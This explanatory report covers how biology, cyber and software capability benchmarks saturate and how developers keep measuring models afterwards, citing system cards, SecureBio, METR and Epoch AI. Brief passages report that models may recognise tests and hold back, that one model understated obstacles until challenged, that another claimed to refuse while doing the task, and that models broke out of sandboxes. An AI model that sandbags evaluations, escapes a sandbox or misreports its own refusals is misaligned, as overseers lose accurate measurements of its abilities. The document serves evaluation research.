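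Detecting refusals takes some care. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for agents, automatically removed provider blocks and technical errors. It then used a second model to read the full record of certain attempts and find refusals by the tested model itself. It excluded all three from the pass rate and reported refusals separately.

A safeguard may also replace the tested model with another. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards mistook science questions for biology or cyber requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through the task. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so a tester who read only the responses would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

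The version to test depends on the stage of the run. During pretraining, the tester can use the checkpoint as it is. Once safety training begins, the ability curve should come from a helpful-only version made from the same point in the run. The release version needs separate tests of how well its safeguards work. Making a helpful-only version takes extra training that could change the model's ability, so the tester should compare both versions on harmless items of similar difficulty.

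Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes similar tests on several snapshots from across training, some with safety training and some helpful-only, as well as on the final release candidate. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says that the company also ran tests without safeguards and could not rule out high chemical and biological risk. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise. Those results describe the product, but outsiders cannot use them to tell whether ability levelled off during training.

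### How 60 benchmarks saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, using the scores of released models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest attainable. If the scores are alike but still far from the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

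They measured this with an index based on the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, both written as fractions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. The usual standard error divides by n, but the study used √n by default so that very large benchmarks would not automatically look unsaturated. The index approaches 1 as the gap between the models shrinks. The study counts values of 0.7 or more, where the gap is less than 0.6 standard errors, as high saturation.

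By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. Scores on some of the 29 may only have stagnated. The researchers used the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index doesn't measure how close the models are to the true maximum.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, though only four were private, so the evidence is weak. The result is plausible, because keeping a test set private stops a model from memorising the answers but not from learning the skill. Open-ended questions saturated as much as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also newer.

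Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because a larger n raises R in the formula and lowers the index. The effect of age is less certain than the study's summary suggests. The saturated share was 42.9% for benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% for those over five. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the two most consistent factors in a joint analysis. None of the 60 benchmarks measured hazardous biology or cyber skill.

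### Applying the index to checkpoints

A developer could replace the five leading models with five successive checkpoints and compare the first with the last. The table shows the result on a 200-item multiple-choice test for three made-up stretches of a training run.

| Stage of the run | Score, first to fifth checkpoint | Index with √n (default) | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% to 26% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
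| Middle | 55% to 61% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Late | 90% to 91% | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With the study's default, all three stretches look highly saturated, even the one where the score rises by six points. Using the full number of items corrects this for the middle stretch. The early stretch still looks as saturated as the late one, because checkpoints are as hard to tell apart at the floor as at the ceiling. The index therefore works only with a separate estimate of the ceiling, such as one from an audit of the answer keys.

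The adaptation also requires checkpoints far enough apart for real growth to show. Scores from five checkpoints saved within a day would look saturated at any stage of the run. The developer can choose an interval over which the score rose by a clearly detectable amount earlier in the run.

The formula treats the errors in the two scores as independent, which is reasonable for models from different companies. Neighbouring checkpoints give the same answers to most items, so the true error in the difference between their scores is usually smaller than the formula assumes, and the index then overstates saturation. Counting the answers that changed in each direction, as in step 3 of the procedure, avoids this problem.

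The test conditions must also be the same for all five checkpoints. If safety training begins between the second and third checkpoints, or the fourth has a larger token budget, the index mixes changes in the model's skill with changes in how well the test measures that skill. Akhtar and colleagues used leaderboards of released models and did not test the index on training runs, so a developer would first need to try it on past runs where harder tests later showed whether the model was still improving.

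## What developers did when biology and cyber tests saturated

Once a developer confirms that a test is saturated, it has to judge the model's danger without that test. Developers have mostly used easy hazardous-capability tests to show that a model lacks a skill, and a score near the ceiling can't show that.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance its model could seriously help someone build a weapon. The developer can give the model an easy test that almost any dangerous model would pass, or a hard test that almost no harmless model would pass. The table uses made-up pass rates to show how each result should change that estimate.

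| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 70% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 4% | 77% |

A model that fails the easy test is very unlikely to be dangerous, but a pass hardly changes the estimate. Passing the hard test is stronger evidence of danger. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass the easy test too. When 98% of them do, a pass leaves the estimate at exactly 10%. The developer has learned nothing new about the danger, and it no longer has the failing result that used to bring the estimate below 1%.

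If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding them, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. By that standard, the developer would release the model without safeguards if it failed the easy test and add them if it passed, even though a model that passed would still probably be harmless. Developers call such a decision precautionary. It depends heavily on the initial 10% estimate, which comes from expert judgement and not from the test, so two companies with the same ceiling score could reasonably decide differently.

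### Biology tests up to mid-2025

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, which covers research-assistant tasks such as working with DNA sequences and finding errors in laboratory protocols.

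By June 2025, WMDP, LAB-Bench and most other public biology tests were largely saturated, and only VCT still had room for higher scores. Models had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but two years later they scored well above the experts and were approaching full marks.

VCT probably lasted longer because its writers chose practical questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The protocol questions in LAB-Bench are more artificial. Their writers put errors into published protocols and asked the model to find them, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A ceiling score on those questions is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker would succeed.

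One decision threshold may have been impossible to reach. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, and no model could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold could be reached.

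### The precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The earlier Claude 3 Opus had not met even the company's most conservative warning thresholds for biology. For Opus 4, Anthropic used a much wider set of tests, including trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help), long virology tasks, VCT and LAB-Bench. It concluded only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold, and called the protections "precautionary and provisional".

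OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 that August. The company treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests made a real danger plausible without providing strong evidence of one. But more runs of the same tests can't confirm or reverse such a decision. More than a year later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this first biology threshold. The company treats its strongest models as if they do, applies the matching safeguards, and now focuses on a second threshold. A model would cross that one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced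 team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

Some developers had test results that could be debated, but Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

### Scores above every expert and far below 100%

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio ran four written tests on the later one. The last column of the table lists the models that did better on the questions they did not refuse.

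| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Models with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern viruses | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| World Class Biology | Very rare specialist knowledge | 53.2% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

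On the first three tests, the checkpoint beat every human expert who had taken them. On the fourth, it beat all but one expert, who had answered only two questions. But it scored less than two-thirds of the marks on every test, so none of the four was saturated in the usual sense.

The comparison with experts, however, had saturated. A model that beats the whole panel ranks in the 100th percentile and can't rise further. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached that rank on three of the four tests. A threshold of "as good as an expert" therefore stops distinguishing between models well before they answer every question correctly. In its own VCT testing, Anthropic treats a score as notable when it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between the company's recent models.

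VCT scores have begun to bunch together. On an updated version of the test, Anthropic measured 55% for Claude Opus 5, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Mythos 5. On the older version, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%. VCT has 322 questions, so a four-point gap is only about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. The models may be equally skilled, or faulty and ambiguous questions may cap scores not far above 60%. An audit of the answer key would help distinguish these explanations.

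Refusals also make the comparison between models weaker than it appears in the table. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its higher score covers less than a tenth of the questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off, but the model itself could still refuse. It almost never refused on three of the written tests, and it refused 4.9% of World Class Biology.

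Refusals were much more common on SecureBio's agent tasks. The later checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one task on avoiding the safety screening of DNA orders. It refused most tasks in a nine-task protein-design test so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Sometimes the model said it was refusing, offered a supposedly safer alternative, and then did work that satisfied the original task. On one protein-design task, every attempt contained a refusal and the model still earned marks. Scoring those attempts as zero would understate the model's skill, and excluding them would leave nothing to score. Agent tasks are the natural next step for a developer whose written tests have saturated, but they are also the tasks a safety-trained model is most likely to refuse.

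### The dispute over high biology scores

The argument that high scores signal a real risk rests mainly on VCT. Its questions concern practical problems that trained virologists often get wrong, so a model that outperforms those virologists could plausibly give a novice advice that few people could. Conversations with the checkpoints support this. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning them and judged some of their research plans comparable to ambitious postdoctoral projects. The later checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study the scientists had carried out but not yet published.

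Sceptics reply that written tests don't measure hands-on skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing experiments and can't easily put into words. Written tests also don't measure whether an attacker could assemble the well-equipped laboratory they would need, which is expensive and hard to do without attracting attention, or carry out the many repeated physical tests required.

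Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 adds another reason for doubt. The model offered optimistic plans and understated obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plans. Users who didn't know what to challenge caught fewer of the errors and carried them forward. A model that answers 58% of VCT correctly gets 42% wrong, and a novice would often be unable to tell which ones.

Ho and Berg think the sceptics are partly right but may overstate the importance of manual skill. The virologists whose views they examined did not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Many people already have access to a laboratory, and some tacit knowledge can be written down. VCT is meant to capture that kind of tacit knowledge.

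Trials in a real laboratory would be more informative than either kind of argument, but they have their own biases. They could exaggerate the danger if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it if the trial is much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined than an attacker. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because a trial for every model release would be expensive. At that pace, most training runs would contain no more than one trial.

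The sceptics' points are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but they don't help a developer rule the danger out. To do that, the developer would need its own model to fail a trial that a dangerous model would very probably pass.

### Cyber tests

AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test one skill or a short piece of work. The hardest of these stopped being hard for the strongest models in 2026, when GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks once AISI removed its token limit. AISI's 32-step network attack still distinguished between released models, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview sometimes completed it and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

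The ranking of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 remains unsettled. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes GPT-5.5 as slightly better at similar attack simulations. The network contains a single long attack, so a model that completed it every time would reach that test's ceiling too.

Success on the range doesn't show that a model can break into a well-defended company, and AISI expected the skill to threaten only weak, unprotected networks at first. But cyber testers can check a high score in a way that biology testers can't, because defenders can lawfully run the model on real software and count the flaws it finds. The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed a record 423 security issues in its products in April 2026 while using Mythos Preview to search the Firefox browser. Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial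 interest in the claim because it sells defences against such attacks, said that three weeks of analysis with frontier models had matched a year of manual testing. Finding a flaw is also only one part of an intrusion. Even so, the evidence that saturated tests reflect a real danger is more direct for cyber than for biology.

### METR's software tasks

METR's software tests show that a test measures strong models poorly when it has only a few very hard tasks. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more. METR runs each task six times, but repeated attempts by one model mostly give the same result, so the six runs of these five tasks provide little more evidence than running each once.

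The upper end of that interval is about 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. Time horizons doubled roughly every four months on METR's earlier trend, so the measurement couldn't distinguish a model from another almost eleven months ahead of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR thought the suite could still show that a much stronger model was stronger, but not by how much.

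In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A model reached the limit of the new suite within about two months. Most of the added long tasks were shorter than 16 hours, so they improved precision around eight hours but left little headroom above that.

The next large update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined public models' skill at AI research, which is also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so the earlier difficulty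 had come from the tasks rather than a stall in the models.

The models were weaker on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can produce variations on existing items, as described earlier, but these results give little support for relying on them to quickly design a whole new test to replace a saturated one.

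METR's suite is mostly software and machine-learning tasks, with some cybersecurity, so these numbers don't measure hazardous skill directly. Cyber tests also have too few long tasks, and new ones are likely to take at least as long to build and check.

### Tests in the 2026 Claude system cards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong restrictions on biology and cyber work, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. The system cards for this model family show several responses to saturated tests.

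One response was to keep the task and add new scores. Anthropic has models predict how well RNA sequences will perform in an experiment and then design better ones, a task that 57 people in the field had also attempted. Earlier cards reported how well the predictions ranked all the sequences and how good the single best design was. Anthropic then found that recent models differed more clearly on two other scores, the prediction score for the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the designs. It now publishes both pairs but applies its warning thresholds only to the original pair, so that the thresholds remain comparable with past cards and the human results.

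Anthropic plans to drop another test from future cards, although models had not saturated it. SecureBio's test on avoiding DNA-order screening grades designs for ten target pathogens on five criteria. All the models reached the maximum on two of the criteria, but Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one pathogen, and even the lower level of concern requires meeting them for all ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically, since the grader may reject valid approaches and pass some designs that wouldn't function. Low scores therefore can't reliably rule out the capability either.

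Anthropic tested Opus 4 on LAB-Bench but no longer included it in the biology tests for Mythos 5.1. It kept three older automated tests for the first threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the notable level of 0.80. Anthropic says its automated tests are necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this class, and it also relies heavily on experts.

Expert ratings have plenty of headroom, but they are coarse and vary between people. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. With ratings this far apart, a small panel could easily miss a moderate improvement between two checkpoints.

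For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also asked graders to estimate how long its users' work would have taken without the model. The average estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An estimate in days has no maximum, so it can keep rising when a percentage can't, but it is still a guess because nobody did the work without the model. In the same exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which helped Anthropic conclude that the model had not crossed the second biology threshold.

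Mythos 5.2's cyber tests varied in how saturated they were. thezvi calls ExploitBench "essentially saturated" and reports substantial progress on CyScenarioBench, with room left to improve. He also reports a score of 341 out of 869 (39%) on ExploitGym, but some of its tasks have no solution, so the model is closer to the real ceiling than 39% suggests.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 therefore missed about 342, and Mythos 5.2 about 190. The test is so large that this gap is about seven standard errors, so the test could still distinguish the models clearly at high scores. If the items were equally difficult,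 another equal gain in ability would add about five percentage points, and the one after that fewer than three. Another drawback is that a model may have read about some of the published vulnerabilities in training.

A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round of bug-hunting had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Fixing the easy bugs makes the rest harder to find, which partly restores the test's difficulty. It can't replace a fixed test, because the target changes between rounds and nobody knows how many bugs are left.

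Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not yet autonomously carry out complete cyber operations that involved developing new attacks and adapting to stay inside a network. thezvi agreed with the company's biology decision but objected that readers couldn't tell what result would have changed either conclusion. That criticism is fair, because a developer that replaces every saturated test may still be unable to rule out a danger convincingly if it doesn't state beforehand which scores would indicate that danger.

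The scores may also have become harder to interpret because models suspected they were being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic's stated worry is that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a hazardous-capability test could also hold back on it, so a flat score would be weaker evidence that its capabilities had stalled.

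### What the published record contains about checkpoints

Nearly all of this evidence compares released models. Ho and Berg used the companies' published model cards, and METR publishes time horizons only for public models. The AISI results compare different models, not stages of one run. A few cases involve unreleased versions, but the published scores don't form a curve across a training run.

| Case | Versions tested | Scores published |
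|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release checkpoints | Written tests for the later one only |
| METR on Mythos Preview | One early version | One time horizon |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5.1, biology | Several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one | One result per test |
| METR on Mythos 5.2 | One early version | A written assessment |

Anthropic generally tests several snapshots and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It therefore has at least part of the curve that outsiders would need, but the biology results for Mythos 5.1 don't include it. Outsiders can't reconstruct the curve from those results either. According to the card's summary, all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, but according to the biology chapter, several scores on refusal-prone tests came from the earlier helpful-only version. A difference between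 two of these tests could therefore reflect which version was tested as well as the model's skill.

The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR received was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic later released, according to thezvi's account of METR's findings. If hazardous skills can also peak before release, the most dangerous checkpoint may exist only inside the company, and tests on the release alone would miss it. Nobody has published a comparable result for biology or cyber skills.

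### If a test saturates during the run

When a test saturates at release, the model stays the same while the developer looks for a harder test, and the developer can delay the release or add safeguards in the meantime. When a test saturates during training, the model keeps changing while the developer writes a new one.

Suppose a biology test reaches its ceiling in week 6 of a 12-week run, and experts then need eight weeks to write, check and calibrate a harder one. The new test will be ready two weeks after the run ends. If ability keeps rising by half a unit a week, the model will have gained another three units by the end of the run that nobody could measure at the time. The developer can save a checkpoint each week and score them all afterwards, which shows how ability rose, but too late for any decision that depended on knowing it.

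Eight weeks is an assumption, but METR's record suggests that building new tests can take longer. About eight months passed between its measurement of Mythos Preview and the November update. Even with a test ready, METR needs at least one to two weeks to set up, run and check an evaluation. In the 12-week run, a result that takes two weeks describes the model as it was one-sixth of the run earlier.

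Precaution also costs more during training. In the earlier example, safeguards costing 1 unit were worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger. If pausing the run costs 10 units and would prevent the same loss of 50, pausing is worthwhile only above 20%. With an estimate of 13%, the developer would add safeguards and keep training. Those safeguards would have to differ from the ones used at release, because filters on public requests do not stop a thief who copies the weights. The developer would need tighter security and limits on internal use, as OpenAI imposed on Astra.

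A developer could act on a forecast instead of waiting for a measurement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies when the company observes "or expects" a specified acceleration. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval included the threshold of 2, thezvi argued that the company couldn't rule out having already crossed it. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A similar rule for biology or cyber skill would let a developer strengthen its controls before its tests saturated, though the forecast would depend on scores from the part of the run in which the tests still worked.

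## Continuing to measure after a test saturates mid-run

The table lists several ways a developer can keep measuring after a test saturates mid-run, in the order a team would probably try them. The times are rough estimates, given first for a team that prepared before the run and then for one that didn't.

| Choice | Time if prepared | Time if not | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link a harder test to the old one | Days | Two months or more | Answers from saved checkpoints on both tests |
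| Join many tests on one scale | Days | Weeks | Several unsaturated tests that the same models have taken |
| Ask more of the same tasks | Days | A week | Reruns of earlier checkpoints under the stricter conditions |
| Read how the model solved items | Days | Two weeks | Complete logs, and reference models of known ability |
| Run a trial with people | Weeks | Months | Participants, a comparison group and a frozen checkpoint |

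### Linking a harder test to the old one

A harder test has its own scale, so an ability of 0.6 on it could be higher or lower than an ability of 1.5 on the old one. Until the tester links the two scales, the developer can't tell whether the model has passed a decision level set on the old scale.

The simplest link uses items that appear in both tests. The tester calibrates each test separately and compares the shared items' difficulties. Suppose they average 1.8 on the old scale with a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.5. On the new scale they average −0.2 with a spread of 0.4. One unit on the new scale is then worth 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 units on the old one. For the averages to match, the constant must be 1.8 − 1.25 × (−0.2) = 2.05, so the conversion is

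old = 1.25 × new + 2.05

A checkpoint at 0.6 on the new scale is at 2.8 on the old one, and its standard error is multiplied by 1.25. The tester divides the new items' discriminations by 1.25 to keep the chances of success the same.

Saved checkpoints can also link the two tests if the tester reruns them on both and applies the same formula to their abilities. Li and colleagues point out that this is rarely possible with people, because few examinees can answer every item. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a reference chapter on educational tests, adds that tiredness, learning and test order can distort the results when the same people take both tests. A frozen checkpoint that starts each item in a fresh session avoids these problems.

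Only checkpoints that both tests can measure are useful for linking the old test to the new one. Suppose the old test works up to an ability of 2.5, the new one works from 1.5 upwards (both on the old scale), and the model gains half a unit a week. Weekly saves would then provide just three usable checkpoints. Daily saves would provide about 15, but neighbouring checkpoints give nearly the same answers, so a few models from other families would add more information.

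The shared items must not be saturated. The estimated difficulty of an item that nearly every calibration model passes is very uncertain, and errors in such estimates inflate their spread. In the example, errors of 0.3 units would raise the new-scale spread from 0.4 to 0.5. This would reduce the slope from 1.25 to 1.0 and make every later gain look a fifth smaller than it was.

Moses repeats a long-standing rule that the shared items should number at least 20 or make up at least 20% of the test. Their average difficulty should be similar to that of the tests. When one test is much harder than the other, no set of items can match both averages, so the best shared items are the hardest old ones that recent checkpoints still sometimes fail.

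Even 20 good shared items leave some error in the link. If the items' two sets of difficulty estimates correlate at 0.9, the slope has a standard error of about 10%. The link then adds an error of about 0.1 units for the checkpoint at 0.6, and nearly 0.4 units for a checkpoint at 2.8 on the new scale, which is far above the shared items.

Switching tests without linking their scores can look like a change in the pace of progress. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the time horizons of seven released models on METR's task suites from before and after January 2026. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). Seven models are enough to reliably detect a stretch of about 25% in the scale. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models, or fewer if the tester chose models spread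 widely across the old suite's range.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite, partly because some were no longer available and others needed changes to the software that lets them use tools. A developer should therefore save the test software along with the checkpoints.

Linking also can't make two tests measure the same skill. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which has more answer options and demands more reasoning. Gains on MMLU-Pro were 1.3 times as large as on MMLU in percentage points but about the same size in log-odds, so the difference came from how the gains were expressed. Matching gains in either form wouldn't show that the tests require the same skill. A team that replaces knowledge questions with long tasks still needs the earlier check for a single scale.

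Errors accumulate when each new test is linked only to the one before it. If each link adds an independent error of 0.1 units, three links together add about 0.17. A consistent bias is worse, since slopes each 5% too steep overstate gains by 16% after three links. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011), a study of 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test, describes multiple links as one way to slow this drift. A developer can do the same by linking a third test to both earlier ones wherever their ranges overlap.

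Writing the harder test causes most of the delay, since the statistics take an afternoon and the reruns a few days. A cyber team may be able to use an existing test instead. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released a new offensive test in late June and that other companies were developing their own. The replacement needs plenty of headroom, which METR's enlarged suite lacked.

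### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends linking to dozens of benchmarks at once. Its formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a right or wrong answer. The first version, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, presented, joined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

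The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML therefore takes longer to saturate but separates similar models less sharply.

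The method works only if the same models have taken several of the tests and scored in the informative range. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and known errors. A late checkpoint that scored above 90% on all but three tests would not qualify. Combining tests that are all saturated produces an index that is also saturated.

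The scale is also least reliable at the top. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. The first checkpoint to do well on these benchmarks could therefore look more capable than it is.

When a flat biology or cyber score might mean a stall, a general index can show that the model is still improving overall, but it provides little information about the hazardous skill itself. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which two test cyber skills and none tests hazardous biology. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. Some models in *Deep Ignorance* matched on MMLU but differed in hazardous biology, which shows how much a general measure can miss.

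A domain index tracks a specific capability more closely than a general index does. Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks to make its Cyber ECI, but *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The Cyber ECI can therefore show a sudden jump in cyber skill, but not whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over the years.

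The Cyber ECI separated two models that had looked alike on saturated tests. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their ceilings. After the harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared, the index put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, as mentioned earlier (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

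The same analysis contains a rare public comparison of two versions of one model. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. The comparison shows that a result from an early checkpoint can be badly out of date by release, but two versions are too few to establish a trend, and they were not given all the same tests.

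An index is slow to detect changes in the pace of progress. In simulations of released models, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in pace after two to three months, by which time a 12-week run would be nearly over. When the pace had not changed, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

A developer can build a better index for its own tests because it has results for individual items. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for mathematics by fitting the two-parameter formula to question-level results from several tests of different difficulty. A biology or cyber version would need the same overlap between models and tests. As with any IRT scale, the developer should keep the item difficulties fixed during the run.

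### Asking more of the same tasks

The team can also make the existing tasks harder to pass without adding new items. One way is to count a task as solved only if the model succeeds on every attempt. The table shows the effect with five independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 80% | 100% | 33% |
| 95% | 100% | 77% |
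| 99% | 100% | 95% |

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably.

Reliability matters most in the cases described earlier where pass@k is unrealistic. But the stricter score quickly reaches its own ceiling if a model tends to either always pass a task or always fail it, as in METR's data. Much of the gap in the table is also just a change of scale. The new information comes from the additional attempts, and each one adds to the cost.

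Evaluators can also cut the token budget. Suppose two checkpoints solve 96 and 97 of 100 tasks with the full budget, and 40 and 55 with a tenth of it. The first gap could easily be chance, but the second is about twice its standard error. The smaller budget shows that the later checkpoint is more efficient, which would make attacks cheaper, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint can do anything harder.

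Tight limits can also hide progress. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, but progress on an index built from WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on working within such limits, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A team that cuts the budget should therefore also keep running the full-budget version.

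The third way is to remove help. Many cyber tests describe the flaw that the model should exploit. OpenAI runs one of them, CVE-Bench, without that description or the program's source code. ExploitBench leaves on the standard security protections that ExploitGym switches off. A biology tester can make a similar change by asking for a written answer instead of offering options, or by leaving out background a specialist would be expected to supply. The tester must then check that the question still has one defensible answer.

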